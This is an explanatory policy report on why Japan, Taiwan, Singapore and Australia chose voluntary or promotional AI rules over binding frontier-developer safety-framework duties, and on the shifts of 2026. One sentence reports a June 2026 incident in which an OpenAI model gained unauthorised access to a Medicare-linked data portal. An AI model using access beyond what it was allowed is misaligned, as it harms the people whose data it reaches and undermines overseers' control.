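# Why Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia chose voluntary or promotional AI laws, and what changed in 2026

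## What a binding safety-framework duty is, and what the four governments chose instead

Between 2019 and early 2026, the governments of Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia chose to address artificial intelligence through guidelines, promotion or statements of principle. None of them passed a law like those adopted in the same period by California, New York and the European Union, which require the companies that build the most capable AI models to plan for severe risks and answer to a public authority for how they manage them. Australia and Japan moved toward binding rules in November 2026, though neither country's measure is law yet. On 10 November the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). On 27 November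 a Japanese government panel outlined a bill to add duties and penalties to the country's AI law, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that people can put to many uses, including ones its developer did not plan. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. Lawmakers needed a measurable way to define this category in law, and they have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

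The "frontier developer" category excludes nearly every business that works with AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that the New York statute's definition does not cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them. It therefore excludes a bank with a chatbot on its website and a start-up that builds its whole product on an OpenAI model.

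A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. The developer names dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against those thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer applies the safeguards in the plan and decides whether they are good enough for release. The largest developers wrote such frameworks before any law required them, as California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of its 2025 statute, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It passed the law because it found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient to protect the public.

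A framework duty is a legal obligation to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Outsiders can then read the framework, and a developer that departs from it breaks the law. Without the duty, a developer can keep its framework private, rewrite it the week before a launch, or ignore it. The laws that impose the duty also set fines for violations and require incident reports, so that the government learns of failures a developer might prefer to hide.

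Developers still write their own frameworks. Neither American statute sets the level of risk at which a developer must stop, and a developer may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a weak framework gives a developer little to comply with, much of the duty's force depends on whether anyone reads the frameworks and objects to weak ones.

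### The three laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation,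 and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page. Legislators repealed an earlier version and replaced it with a text that closely follows California's, including the computing threshold, the revenue test and the list of topics a published framework must cover. The amending bill, also on the Senate's website, is stricter in several ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs.

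The European Union imposes the duty less directly. Since 2 August 2025 its AI Act has placed extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The framework itself comes from a voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories commit to adopting a framework and notifying the EU's AI Office of it, but they publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption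 of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

A company that declines to sign the European code must still meet the statutory obligations and prove compliance in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The European framework duty therefore binds companies only indirectly. The public also sees less than in the American states, where companies must publish the whole framework online, apart from redactions for trade secrets and security. The European regulator, however, can ask for much more.

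For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million.

### Weaker instruments

Governments can choose from several instruments short of a framework duty, and these four have used most of them. The lightest is voluntary guidance, meaning government standards or guidelines that no official can enforce and that carry no legal penalty when ignored. Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, according to the summary in Chee (2026), *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*. Australia issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024. Such guidance can still matter in practice, since a large customer may write it into a contract.

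Taiwan passed a basic act, which is a statute that sets principles and tasks for government and leaves detailed duties to later rules. Most of its instructions go to ministries, so its effect on companies depends on whether officials write those rules and what they require.

Japan's 2025 AI law is a promotion act, a statute whose main purpose is to increase the development and use of a technology. A promotion act can also be a basic act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the Japanese law as a "fundamental law" in structure, which is the same legal form as a basic act. The law's one direct obligation on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, a common phrase in Japanese legislation that is not legally binding.

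All four countries also have laws on privacy, consumer protection, finance or medicine that apply whether a person or software makes the decision. Australia's government took this approach in its National AI Plan. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, refers to "fit-for-purpose legislation" and to new targeted laws where needed. Sector laws are stronger than guidance because they carry penalties, but they mostly govern particular uses and harms. For example, a privacy regulator can punish a clinic whose chatbot leaks patient records, but it usually has no right to know what the model's developer found in testing before release.

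An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to compel anyone. Such a body can still be useful without legal power. The chairs who led the drafting of the European safety code cited Britain's institute, which has no regulation to enforce, as a model for recruiting technical experts. Australia's mandatory guardrails were ten binding requirements for high-risk AI that the government proposed in September 2024 and later shelved.

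The third term, a penalty-backed order, means an official instruction that a company must obey or face a fine or other punishment. Japan's proposed amendment relies on such orders. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a fuller version of the Jiji report, describes a power to issue orders to AI operators and punish those that disobey. An earlier outline, of 18 November, limited penalties to failures to report or to follow orders, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Except for failures to report, an official in Japan would have to notice a problem and issue an order before a company risked punishment, whereas a large developer in California is liable as soon as it departs from its own framework.

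### The four governments in December 2026

| Government | Instrument | Date | Duty on developers | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks, alongside sector law | From 2019 | None under the frameworks | None under the frameworks | Still voluntary; government studying stronger safeguards |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Passed May 2025; fully in force 1 September 2025 | Endeavour to cooperate with government measures | None | In force; panel outlined an amending bill on 27 November 2026; bill not yet before parliament |
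| Australia | Voluntary AI Safety Standard, then the National AI Plan, alongside sector law | September 2024; December 2025 | None under the standard or the plan | None under the standard or the plan | Government announced mandatory duties on 10 November 2026; not yet law |
| Taiwan | Artificial Intelligence Basic Act | Passed December 2025 | None directly | None | In force, still without penalties |

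### Where the developers are

The drafting chairs of the European code named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in 2025. All three companies have their headquarters in California. The main competitors outside the United States, including DeepSeek, are Chinese. Japanese companies train their own models, but none of the four countries has a developer of comparable standing.

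A law of this kind usually applies wherever a company offers its model. The New York statute covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Albanese's standards are for frontier companies operating in Australia, and the Japanese outline of 18 November covers overseas operators. Jiji reported that the later outline's duty to prevent cyberattacks was "apparently" written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A framework duty imposed by Japan or Australia would therefore fall mostly on foreign companies.

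A duty that begins at 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue would spare almost every AI company in the four countries, which weakens the common objection that binding rules would burden local start-ups. The objection is stronger against a lower threshold. The European chairs drafted their code assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A government that copied the European threshold could end up covering some of its own companies. Local firms could also suffer indirectly if a foreign developer delayed or withheld a model to avoid the rule.

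The location of the developers also affects what a government can enforce and what it gains by trying. California has the companies' offices, records and staff within its borders, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. Australia's main means of enforcement is restricting access to its market, which means a dispute with large American companies and perhaps with their government. A separate Australian publication rule is also less valuable because Australians can already read the frameworks that California requires companies to post online. However, this access gives Australia no incident reports and no power to act on what it reads.

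### Stated and inferred reasons

Explanations for the four governments' choices come in two kinds, which need different evidence. One kind is the reason a government itself gave, for which the evidence is a document or speech, preferably from the time of the decision. Japan's Cabinet Office, for example, says on its page *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* that AI development and use in Japan lag behind and that many citizens are anxious about the risks, so the 2025 law should promote innovation while responding to those risks. The page shows what reason the government gave, but not whether that reason drove the decision, because governments tend to publish their most presentable motives.

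An inferred reason is one that an observer supplies. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that Japan's strategy "likely aims to draw investment by offering a less burdensome regulatory environment", and the word "likely" marks this as an inference. It is plausible because the same article cites a 2024 white paper with the ambition of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country", and a Cabinet Office summary that emphasizes the country's low private investment in AI. To be well supported, such an inference needs evidence that officials considered the factor when they chose, such as drafts, minutes or submissions from companies. The timing must fit, and the explanation must still hold when compared with governments that faced the same pressure and chose differently. South Korea is a useful test because it has a binding law.

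In September 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said that new voluntary guidance would help businesses grow and attract investment. In November 2026 the government presented mandatory duties for frontier developers as a way to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government may have sincerely wanted investment both times, but that aim cannot explain why it moved from voluntary guidance to binding duties. One possible explanation is an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

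## Singapore builds a voluntary system, 2019 to mid-2026

Singapore published a general AI governance framework in January 2019. It later added a testing toolkit, AI Verify (2022), a framework for generative AI (2024) and a framework for AI agents (2026). All four are voluntary. Most of the guidance is for businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and only the 2024 framework contains much guidance for companies that train models.

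### The Model Framework of 2019 and 2020

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator, released the Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019 and a second edition there a year later. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is meant for organisations "deploying AI solutions at scale", not for firms whose off-the-shelf software has gained an AI feature in an update.

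The guidance recommends that a company set up internal oversight of its AI, decide how closely a human should supervise each kind of automated decision, manage its data and models carefully, and tell the people affected how it uses the technology. A company should do more of this when a wrong decision could cause more harm. PDPC contrasts a medical diagnosis with a product recommendation. A separate guide, written with the World Economic Forum, lets companies compare their practices with the recommendations.

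PDPC left severe risks out of the 2020 edition, which does not address catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI, and leaves the danger of AI "falling into hands of wrong people" for others to study. This was reasonable at the time, since the foreword's example of an advanced text generator was GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots. But Singapore kept building on that edition after the models changed.

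### How AI Verify works

Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, launched AI Verify in Davos on 25 May 2022. It consists of software and a checklist that companies can use to test their own AI systems against principles such as fairness, safety and accountability.

The company first decides what its report should contain. It then loads the model and some test data into the toolkit, as AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains. Everything stays on the company's own systems, according to an annex from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, known until 2024 as the Ministry of Communications and Information, or MCI). The software feeds inputs to the model and examines the outputs without looking inside it. One test ranks the inputs that most affect the model's decisions, another checks whether the model stays accurate when the software alters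 the data, and a third compares error rates between groups of people, such as men and women.

Next, the company works through a checklist, which had 85 items in 2023. It marks each item "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable", where "Yes" means it has documents to prove it. The toolkit then turns the test results and answers into a report.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) gives the results for an invented company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The company answered "Yes" to 32 items, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% after the software altered the data, and the report advises the company to explore ways of making the model more robust. Race and gender are among the eight inputs that drive the model's predictions, and the report advises the company to consider telling stakeholders which inputs matter.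 For fairness, the company chooses the measure of error and decides how large a gap between groups it will accept. If it accepts the gap, the report recommends nothing further. The summary page gives no overall grade.

The company also decides who sees the report. In a written answer to Parliament in November 2023, MCI (2023) described AI Verify as a way for companies to show stakeholders their performance by sharing reports. The process does not send poor results to a regulator. A company can also hire an outside auditor to use the framework.

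A company that does not use the AI Verify toolkit faces no penalty, but it lacks a document that might reassure customers. It is still subject to the same privacy, employment and financial laws. In MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, officials said that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe.

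The toolkit was also poorly suited to the most capable models. In 2023 it supported only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to sort or score new cases, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the toolkit, states in *About artificial intelligence (AI)* that the toolkit could not test generative AI. An update on 29 May 2025 extended the checklist to generative systems. The version in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks, including 17 on safety, up from nine in the sample report.

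A separate open-source tool, Project Moonshot, and IMDA's Starter Kit of recommended tests now cover language models. The kit concentrates on five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Results on all five would be useful to a bank choosing a chatbot, but most would be of little use to a government worried about models helping with biological weapons.

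### Generative AI and agents

Of the Singapore documents, AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) is the closest in subject to a safety framework. It covers nine areas, including training data, security and research on keeping models under human control. It acknowledges "future catastrophic risks" and says existing tests fall far short of a robust safety assessment.

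Its main proposal for model developers is a standard disclosure, which it compares to a food label. A developer would describe its training data, computing infrastructure, test results, safeguards, known risks, intended uses and handling of user data. California requires large developers to publish some of the same information. But the proposed disclosure describes a finished product and, unlike a safety framework, doesn't commit the developer to anything in advance.

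The same document recommends that developers give outside researchers a channel for reporting flaws, and it cites the software industry's usual 90 days for fixing them. It also says companies should have internal procedures for reporting incidents and should notify the government in serious cases, but it leaves "severe" incidents to be defined later. Governments, it adds, will need to know more about models that may pose high risks, and policymakers could set a threshold above which extra oversight applies. So by 2024 Singapore had considered a threshold similar to the American and European ones. In July 2026 a member of parliament, Alex Yeo, asked which risk factors or thresholds would lead the government to regulate a high-risk use of AI. MDDI (2026) listed general considerations, such as the nature of the harm and whether existing measures work, but gave no threshold.

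The framework for agents again addressed businesses that use AI. Agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as updating a database or making a payment. Teo launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. It is for organisations that build agents in-house or buy them, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the framework, they should limit what an agent can access, require human approval at important points, test and control the agent throughout its life, and tell users what it can do. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

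### Where Singapore uses binding law

Singapore's voluntary system does not reflect a general reluctance to regulate. In October 2024 Parliament made it a crime during elections to publish fabricated content that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The bill took about five weeks to pass and covers only online election advertising, according to *Assurance as Infrastructure*, an August 2026 analysis of Singapore's system by the law professor Lim How Khang.

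Lim reports that Singapore's authorities issued Meta the first directive of its kind under the Online Criminal Harms Act in September 2025, over scammers impersonating other people. By early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google. The Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police order a bank to restrict a customer's account when they believe the customer is about to pay a scammer. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act sets up a commission to deal with harms that include AI-enabled harassment, according to Conventus Law.

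Financial supervision combines penalties with guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine institutions in July 2025. Lim cites the penalties as evidence of enforcement in general, but they are not direct evidence about AI. In November 2025, MAS consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. Banks have more reason to take such guidelines seriously than software companies have to adopt AI Verify, because MAS also supervises the banks.

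In an October 2025 answer about AI agents, MDDI (2025) said that existing rules already cover many AI risks, citing the Workplace Fairness Act, the data protection law, and sector guidelines in healthcare, finance and law. Under the Workplace Fairness Act, which had not yet come into force as of July 2026, an employer that rejects applicants unfairly cannot use an algorithm as an excuse. The data protection law covers personal information that a company feeds into a model.

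These laws apply to harm in Singapore and to people or companies the authorities can reach there, such as a candidate's opponent, a bank or a social media platform. They do not require developers to disclose their pre-release testing. The government therefore does regulate AI, but has chosen to leave the training of advanced models alone. The directives to Meta, Apple and Google are also evidence against the idea that Singapore holds back because it fears confronting American companies. That fear might still discourage rules about how those companies build their products, because such rules are more intrusive than an order to deal with scams.

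### The reasons ministers gave

The reason officials have given most consistently for the voluntary system is that the government does not yet know what to require. In *Collaborative, incremental approach is Singapore's way to regulate digital domain* (2022), republished by the Economic Development Board (EDB), Singapore's investment promotion agency, Teo argued that writing rules without understanding the technology would put the government in "a very difficult position". She preferred to legislate piece by piece. A year later, MCI (2023) told Parliament that it could not apply one rule to every use of AI or anticipate every risk. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said that Singapore had to gain experience with AI to regulate it well (Goh, 2023, *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience*). In February 2026, MDDI still described testing standards as under development.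 In July, Teo said the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

Ministers gave this reason when they made the decisions and kept to it for four years, so there is little reason to doubt they meant it. It is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which could be obsolete within a year, but a much weaker one against a framework duty, which lets the developer choose the tests. The ministry did not discuss that option in its answers to Parliament.

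A second aim is to attract AI companies and get the rest of the economy using their products. In MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit* (2024), Teo contrasted countries that want to build frontier models with Singapore, which emphasizes "enterprise use". MLex reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a similar point in 2026, saying that the country's advantage lies in trusted governance and rapid deployment, not in building the largest models.

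Singapore is attracting large investments for a small country. According to the government's *NAIS update*, a revision of the National AI Strategy published on 20 May 2026, Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations by 2028, and Microsoft is on track to invest S$7 billion by 2029. More than 70 companies have set up AI centres there. The government also announced partnerships that month with Google and OpenAI, both of which would fall under a framework duty, according to EDB's *Singapore updates National AI Strategy, partners Google and OpenAI*.

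Singapore's officials openly aim to attract companies, and they present good governance as a way to do so. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told an audience in Washington in April 2026 that the rules should be neither too tight nor so loose that companies "run wild", according to DPEX Network's *Singapore's rules on AI will neither be too tight*. Officials do not say they kept the rules voluntary to please these investors. It is plausible to infer that the government rejected duties on developers in order to attract companies, but the same wish for a reputation as a trusted hub could also support a modest binding rule.

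Singapore's size matters too, although Lim makes this argument more directly than ministers do. A small, open economy cannot use domestic law alone to change how companies build frontier models. If Singapore imposed a demanding duty, a developer might decide that the market was not worth serving. Teo came close to this argument in a 2024 Financial Times interview. Asked whether AI needed a global discussion, she agreed that Singapore could not act by itself, but said that global talks are slow and that Singapore's own measures could serve as a reference for others. The election law had just passed, so she evidently did not think that a small country must always wait for global talks.

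### Influence through shared standards

Singapore has wanted to be a reference point from the beginning. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) describes itself as Singapore's attempt to contribute to the global discussion on AI ethics. In keeping with this aim, the government launched AI Verify, the agent framework and both editions of the Model Framework in Davos, in front of foreign ministers and executives.

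Much of the detailed work consists of mappings, which match the items in one framework with their equivalents in another so that a company can use the same evidence for both. IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed a joint mapping of AI Verify and NIST's voluntary risk framework in October 2023, according to the ministerial answer reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The AI Verify Foundation also offers mappings to NIST's guidance on generative AI, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Singapore is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which the strategy update says would be the first global standard for testing generative AI.

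This saves companies that sell in several countries from duplicating work. It also gives Singapore a say in documents that a country of its size would otherwise have to accept from others. But Lim warns that a test done in Singapore is worth little if nobody abroad recognises it.

In its own region, Singapore worked through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In July 2023 the ministry told Parliament that it hoped to use its turn chairing the region's digital ministers' meeting to develop an ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The ministers endorsed the guide in February 2024. It is voluntary and built around the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework. Singapore now leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and will chair ASEAN itself in 2027. Voluntary guidance suits this strategy because governments with very different legal systems can endorse it without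 passing a law. But binding rules can also spread influence, as the EU's have, at least when the market is so large that companies will not leave it.

### An agency with two jobs

IMDA's position suggests an institutional explanation, because the agency both develops the digital industry and regulates telecommunications and media. On the website that carries *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), IMDA describes its work as building "a vibrant digital economy" and introduces itself as a regulator that issues licences. It is also the privacy regulator, because Singapore's data protection law designates it as the PDPC. Its chief executive, Lew Chuen Hong, addressed a privacy conference in July 2023 as PDPC commissioner (Lew (2023), in *Opening remarks for PDPC Commissioner at IAPP Asia Privacy Forum*).

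IMDA works closely with companies that a framework duty would cover. It developed AI Verify in consultation with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. When it set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop the toolkit further, it became one of seven "premier members" alongside Google, Microsoft and IBM, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). That month, IMDA director Lee Wan Sie told CNBC that Singapore was "currently not looking at regulating AI", in an interview carried by Newsio's *Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet* (2023).

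The agency's structure probably made voluntary cooperation the easy first choice, but it does not explain why the government stayed with it. An agency that depends on companies' cooperation to build its tools has a reason to avoid antagonising them, and it learns about the technology from people who would prefer not to be regulated. However, there is no direct evidence that this shaped the outcome. Ministers and Parliament decide whether to legislate, and no official has cited the agency's structure as a reason. The agency's staff can also enforce rules when a law gives them the power. As the PDPC, the agency has published enforcement decisions since 2016, and the penalties in its best-known case, over a data breach at the health group SingHealth, came to S$1 million. MAS similarly promotes Singapore as a financial centre and penalises banks.

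In July 2023, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would study creating a separate AI regulator. The ministry replied with its argument against a single rule for all uses of AI, but did not address whether one agency should both promote and regulate the technology.

### Uptake and criticism

Official figures show interest in the system but don't measure its effects. More than 50 companies expressed interest in the 2022 pilot of AI Verify, according to IMDA. By May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation had more than 250 corporate members worldwide. A related scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, pairs companies that use generative AI or agents with independent testing firms. It had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors by the same month.

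The count of 30 tested applications is the most informative of these numbers because outsiders did the testing. But 30 is few for three years of the foundation's work, and the tests covered applications rather than the underlying models. Membership proves only that a company joined. The strategy update does not give the number of companies that have completed an AI Verify report, the share that fixed what they found, or any measure of harm avoided. Without such figures, it is hard to know whether the voluntary system changed how companies behave or mainly documented what careful companies already did.

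Members of parliament have pressed the government on this problem. In November 2023 See Jinli Jean asked how it would ensure that companies with AI-driven businesses, such as online platforms, joined the foundation, and whether consumers would have somewhere to report irresponsible uses of AI. The ministry replied that technical standards were at an early stage and that AI Verify was voluntary. It said people with complaints should go to the existing authorities, such as the manpower ministry for discrimination at work or MAS for banking. This answers the question about complaints reasonably well but leaves the first one open, because a platform can still decline to test its systems.

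In May 2026 the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agent framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) said that uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving. It did not name a trigger for enforceable standards, but said it would monitor how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

The government's best defence is that voluntary guidance is a stage in making rules. In its July 2026 answer, the ministry explained that guidelines may not be for compliance at first, but give regulators feedback for later policy. The strategy update makes the same case and adds that the government "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Singapore's record offers some support for this, since the election law shows that Parliament can act within weeks. But the feedback is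 limited. Companies that volunteer for testing are likely to be the ones with the least to hide, and most of what they submit is a finished product such as a customer-service chatbot. Regulators therefore learn a good deal about chatbots but very little about what a frontier developer discovers before release.

Lim, who is broadly sympathetic to the system, identifies the same gap. Sector regulators can supervise AI once a bank or clinic uses it. But if a flaw lies in the underlying model, or someone abroad uses a model to attack Singapore's networks, there may be no local business to hold responsible. He leaves such cases to security agencies or future legislation.

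By May 2026 the government had partly moved away from its 2023 position that it was not looking at regulation. In the strategy update, it committed to assess whether Singapore needs a general AI law, while keeping any approach "practical and calibrated". Ministers did not begin to discuss stronger safeguards seriously until September.

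## International AI diplomacy turns from safety to competition, 2023 to 2025

While Singapore was building its voluntary system, the main international agreements on advanced AI were voluntary too. In 2023 and 2024, governments and companies agreed on a code of conduct and a set of safety commitments that cover much of what California later made compulsory. In January 2025 the United States turned against this approach, and it soon began threatening tariffs over other countries' digital rules. The dates and the published trade texts give only limited support to the idea that American pressure stopped Japan, Taiwan and Australia from adopting binding rules. The timing has encouraged this idea, because all three made major decisions about AI law in 2025.

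### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process that May. Its main product was the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test models before release for severe risks, including whether they could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or copy themselves. They should also publish a report on each significant new release, share information about incidents and protect their models from theft.

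The fifth action, to "develop, implement and disclose" risk management policies, is close to a framework duty without legal force. Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but the code sets no thresholds, so organisations judge for themselves which risks are substantial.

The G7 asked companies to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also accepted that jurisdictions would implement the code in different ways. A government could therefore treat the code as a first step towards legislation or as a substitute for it.

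At first, outsiders had no standard way to compare what companies were doing under the code. On 7 February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a scheme to publish companies' own reports on how they manage risks. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that agreed to take part. Seven were Japanese, including NTT and Softbank, and six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI were not on the list.

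The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. That is a respectable number for a voluntary scheme, but the OECD does not certify what companies report, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is not an endorsement. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the framework, mainly to attract small and medium-sized companies. The simpler version may spread good habits, but it does little to increase scrutiny of the few companies that train frontier models.

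Countries outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima AI Process by joining its Friends Group. Australia joined on 2 May 2024, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) also lists Singapore and Japan as members, but not Taiwan, which China's objections keep out of most international bodies. Members commit only to supporting the "spirit" of the process. The United States was still on the list in October 2025, nine months after its change of policy.

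### The Seoul commitments

Companies made more specific promises at the AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. Sixteen signed up at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris.

Under the commitments, a company decides in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it chose that level. It assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model reaches that level, the company follows a process it has set out and continues only if safeguards bring the risk back down. If no safeguards are good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model.

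As written, the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments goes further than the California and New York statutes. But nobody can fine a company for breaking the commitments, and a company can change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments still mattered for the debate about legislation, because they gave governments a list of duties that leading developers had already accepted. Governments reluctant to legislate could also argue for waiting to see whether companies kept their word.

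None of the original 16 companies has its headquarters in Japan, Taiwan, Singapore or Australia. The signatories agreed to share more detail than they publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, which the text defines by the location of a company's headquarters. The US government therefore has a recognised claim to information from OpenAI, while the Australian or Japanese government would have to persuade the company that it was a trusted actor too.

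Australia, Japan and Singapore made their own promises at Seoul, recorded in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Their leaders signed a short declaration on 21 May, and their ministers signed a longer statement the next day. Taiwan signed neither. The ministers recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models available in their countries. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

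A "framework" could be voluntary, so the ministers did not promise legislation. But they accepted that governments were partly responsible for managing frontier risk, even in countries with no frontier developers. Four months later, Australia proposed its mandatory guardrails.

### Washington changes course

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to share their safety test results with the federal government. Three days later, Trump signed an order that aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

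Vice President JD Vance took this message to the Paris summit on 11 February. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* highlights his statement that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* reports that he also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said that "America cannot and will not accept that". His audience was mainly European, but any government considering duties for frontier developers could see that the warning might apply to it too.

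Australia, Japan and Singapore signed the AI Action Summit's final statement, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. China also signed, somewhat surprisingly, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Australia had helped to steer the summit, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

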